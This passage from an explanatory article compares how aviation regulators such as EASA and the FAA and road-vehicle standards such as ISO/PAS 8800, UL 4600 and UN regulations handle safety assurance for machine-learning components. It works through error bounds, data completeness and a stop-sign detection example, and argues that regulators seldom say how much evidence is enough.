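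The team can turn the parameter into a data requirement by dividing the 12 hours into 12 bands and requiring images from each. A dataset recorded only in the morning would then leave half the bands empty. Cofer's team deliberately trained a taxiing network on such a dataset, and checking the data against this requirement would have revealed the gap before training began.

Complete data include every band, while representative data also have roughly the right proportion in each. A dataset with one foggy image in a million may be complete, but it is almost useless for judging performance in fog. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a research project on approving machine learning, offers a grid for choosing methods to check both properties. Developers still have to define the domain themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen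 and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA gives them no further guidance on how to do it. The paper proposes a standard table for defining the domain and tests it on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting domain was more detailed than others published for the same task.

Generalisation is the hardest objective to meet, because the developer must put a number on errors that nobody has observed. One way is to test the finished model on n independent images that played no part in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

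true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose a model gets 1% of 10,000 images wrong, and the team accepts a 0.1% chance that the bound fails (δ = 0.001). The margin is then 1.9 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 2.9%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 3.5 million images. The bound assumes that the images come from the same mix of conditions as real operation, and it limits only the average error.

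As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the generalisation objective requires a bound but does not specify its value. Developers can add theoretical bounds based on the model's complexity, but for large networks these are often too loose to be useful. Robustness needs separate evidence about small disturbances, such as camera noise, and about adverse or abnormal conditions.

### What is in force, and for which functions

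The EU AI Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, with obligations that take effect in phases. In response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, EASA drafted NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment issued for public comment. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It applies to AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA can use special conditions to apply its guidance to individual projects.

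In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during operation. Reinforcement learning makes the data objectives harder to apply. As with the sepsis policy, there may be no agreed right answer to use as a label, and the situations a policy encounters depend partly on its own earlier actions, so a dataset collected beforehand can't fully represent them.

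The main industry standard is ED-324/ARP6983, which the European standards body EUROCAE and its US counterpart SAE are writing together. Following it would be voluntary, but authorities could accept it as a way to comply with their rules, as they do with DO-178C. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a draft went out for comment in summer 2025, and publication was planned for the third quarter of 2026. The final text may differ from the drafts that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe.

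The first version of the committee's guidance will reportedly cover only assurance levels C and D, the less critical ones, because members could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA has the same restriction for now and accepts only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Restricting guidance to C and D avoids much of the problem with structural coverage for now, because only level A requires MC/DC, which has no replacement yet for learned components.

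The restriction keeps learned components out of airliner functions whose failure could be catastrophic, since those functions require level A. It is weaker for small aircraft. EUROCAE notes that such functions may require only level C in many general aviation aircraft.

### Has anyone certified a learned avionics function?

The best-documented attempt is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document that settles how a novel design can meet existing rules. This agreement is a necessary step towards certification, but it doesn't certify the function.

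Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is level D, so even conventional software would need no structural coverage. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, as the lookup table does for ACAS Xu. The project could therefore settle which documents an applicant must provide without solving the problem of a camera that has to recognise pedestrians.

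Daedalean, a Swiss company, took on a harder task with a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025. Later that year, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told the journalist Alex Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether EASA granted any. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, lists the agency's guidance, research and proposals but no approved system.

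### A missed stop sign under ISO/PAS 8800

For cars, the closest counterpart to learning assurance is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which still covers hardware faults and ordinary software errors. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives a worked example that is a fuller version of the stop-sign case from Paterson and colleagues. Hawkins also helped develop AMLAS.

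| Link in the chain | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car misses a stop sign |
| Vehicle | A permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles |
| Learned component | Correct detection in 95% of frames with a stop sign within 80 m; position accurate to 1.2 m; a limit on false detections |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, also in the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage |
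| Data | Requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness |
| Test | Independent verification images, with extra difficult cases such as partly hidden signs in fog at low light |

The example is only illustrative, and Hawkins says a real project would repeat the stages many times. But it shows how much a developer can leave unresolved even with a document for every link.

The permitted number of missed signs is unspecified, so the step to 95% is still as hard to check as in Paterson and colleagues' version. A model can also fail on many frames together, as in the lane-centring and taxiing examples. If it misses every frame for one stop sign in 20, it can still reach 95%, but a car that encounters 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles would drive past 25 of them without stopping.

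The next step has a mathematical gap. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it report more signs but also raise more false alarms. Average precision measures this trade-off as the area under a curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across the kinds of sign. A detector that never raises a false alarm but can find only 90% of the stop signs, however low the threshold, has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its area is exactly 0.90. It satisfies the requirement for the model but not the 95% from which that requirement was derived. Hawkins acknowledges that the developer must justify the choice of 0.90, but the example contains no justification.

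The limit on false detections is also unclear. Under it, the component shall not detect a non-existent stop sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this would allow false detections in 98% of frames. It probably means that at least 99% of frames must be free of them. At 30 frames per second, that still permits 18 false detections a minute, which later processing would have to filter out.

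The completeness requirement calls for samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. One image of each kind in each combination of conditions would take 74,304 images, minus those for impossible combinations. The example's check counts images for each condition separately, which is much easier to pass than a check of every combination. It showed too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added artificial ones.

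The images also come from Germany, although the car is meant for Britain. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use, but the set may still lack some British signs. Signs mostly stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain, so a relevance check should also cover where signs appear in the image.

In the final test, the chosen model kept its average precision of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The example doesn't convert that setting into visibility in metres or into the four levels of fog. The stated goal is for the model to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example reports no comparison with drivers.

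ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the model meets its requirements in only part of the input space. If tests show that the model fails in dense fog, for example, that team can address the hazard by adding another sensor, installing a fog monitor or excluding dense fog from the operational design domain.

### Safety cases for the whole vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the AI system inside a vehicle. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in April 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires the developer to write a safety case and have it independently assessed, and it lists many hazards and common mistakes to consider. It doesn't set a pass mark such as a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

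United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. The United States does not apply them, so they would not have covered the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It requires the manufacturer to give the approval authority a documented safety analysis, which the authority audits in addition to testing the car. The UN's vehicle forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after countries receive notice of it, so this one is unlikely to be binding before 2027.

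The main differences between the two industries are as follows:

| | European aviation | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | EU AI Act binding; NPA 2025-07 a proposal; concept papers guidance; ED-324 voluntary | ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 voluntary; UN regulations binding where countries apply them |
| Unit of traceability | Dataset, training process and model version | Safety requirement, linked to data requirements and tests |
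| Structural coverage | Kept for conventional code, no use for the model | Kept for conventional code under ISO 26262, absent for the model in the BSI example |
| Data evidence | Complete and accurate data for the operating domain, and a numerical bound on error for new data | Relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data, with a separate verification set |
| Role of monitors | A possible means of compliance, and extra protection where engineers can't fully explain the model | One of several measures against model errors, such as rejecting poor images and moving to a safe state |
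| After release | Record data for continuous safety assessment; reassess the evidence if the computing platform changes | Use weaknesses found in operation to improve the data; the draft UN regulation adds monitoring and reporting |

The clearest technical difference is the requirement for a bound on error, since the BSI example gives a test score without a margin. ISO/PAS 8800 is more explicit about linking each data requirement to a safety requirement.

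### Required evidence without a required amount

The main criticism of these texts is that they specify what evidence to produce but seldom how much is enough. An applicant could therefore provide every required document and still not know whether the authority will accept a bound of 3% or insist on 0.3%. Werner and colleagues add that EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives.

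The FAA has a related objection, that ED-324 concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties, such as its expected error, the confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The SMIRK case supports this view, because its developers followed a careful process and the missed construction worker showed up only in the model's results. Process records are still necessary because no test of the finished model can reveal that somebody used the same images for training and verification.

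Regulators have reasons for leaving the amount of evidence open. EASA argues that the effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A number suitable for a system that recommends a cruising altitude would be far too low for one that steers. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it standardises the evidence. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in its voluntary guidance on autonomous systems so that the guidance fits many kinds of system. It expects users to justify how they interpret these words.

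These are good reasons not to set one number for every system, but they don't justify letting each developer choose a number alone. Developers tend to settle on what their model can achieve. Both the SMIRK team and the lane-centring researchers ended up with a looser limit than they had first specified or derived. Regulators could make it harder to loosen targets in this way by requiring developers to derive each target before testing and to get independent approval for any later change. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed policies for common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect.

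Regulators could also set a minimum amount of test evidence for each level of criticality. MC/DC is a precedent. Nobody derived it from an acceptable accident rate, yet every developer of level A software uses it to judge when the tests have covered enough of the code. A comparable rule for a learned component might require 300 independent samples without a failure in every listed combination of conditions. By the rule of three, passing would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in each combination is below 1%. The stop-sign example would need about 518,000 images, ten times the size of the whole dataset. A regulator would have to require that many images or accept a weaker limit on the failure rate.
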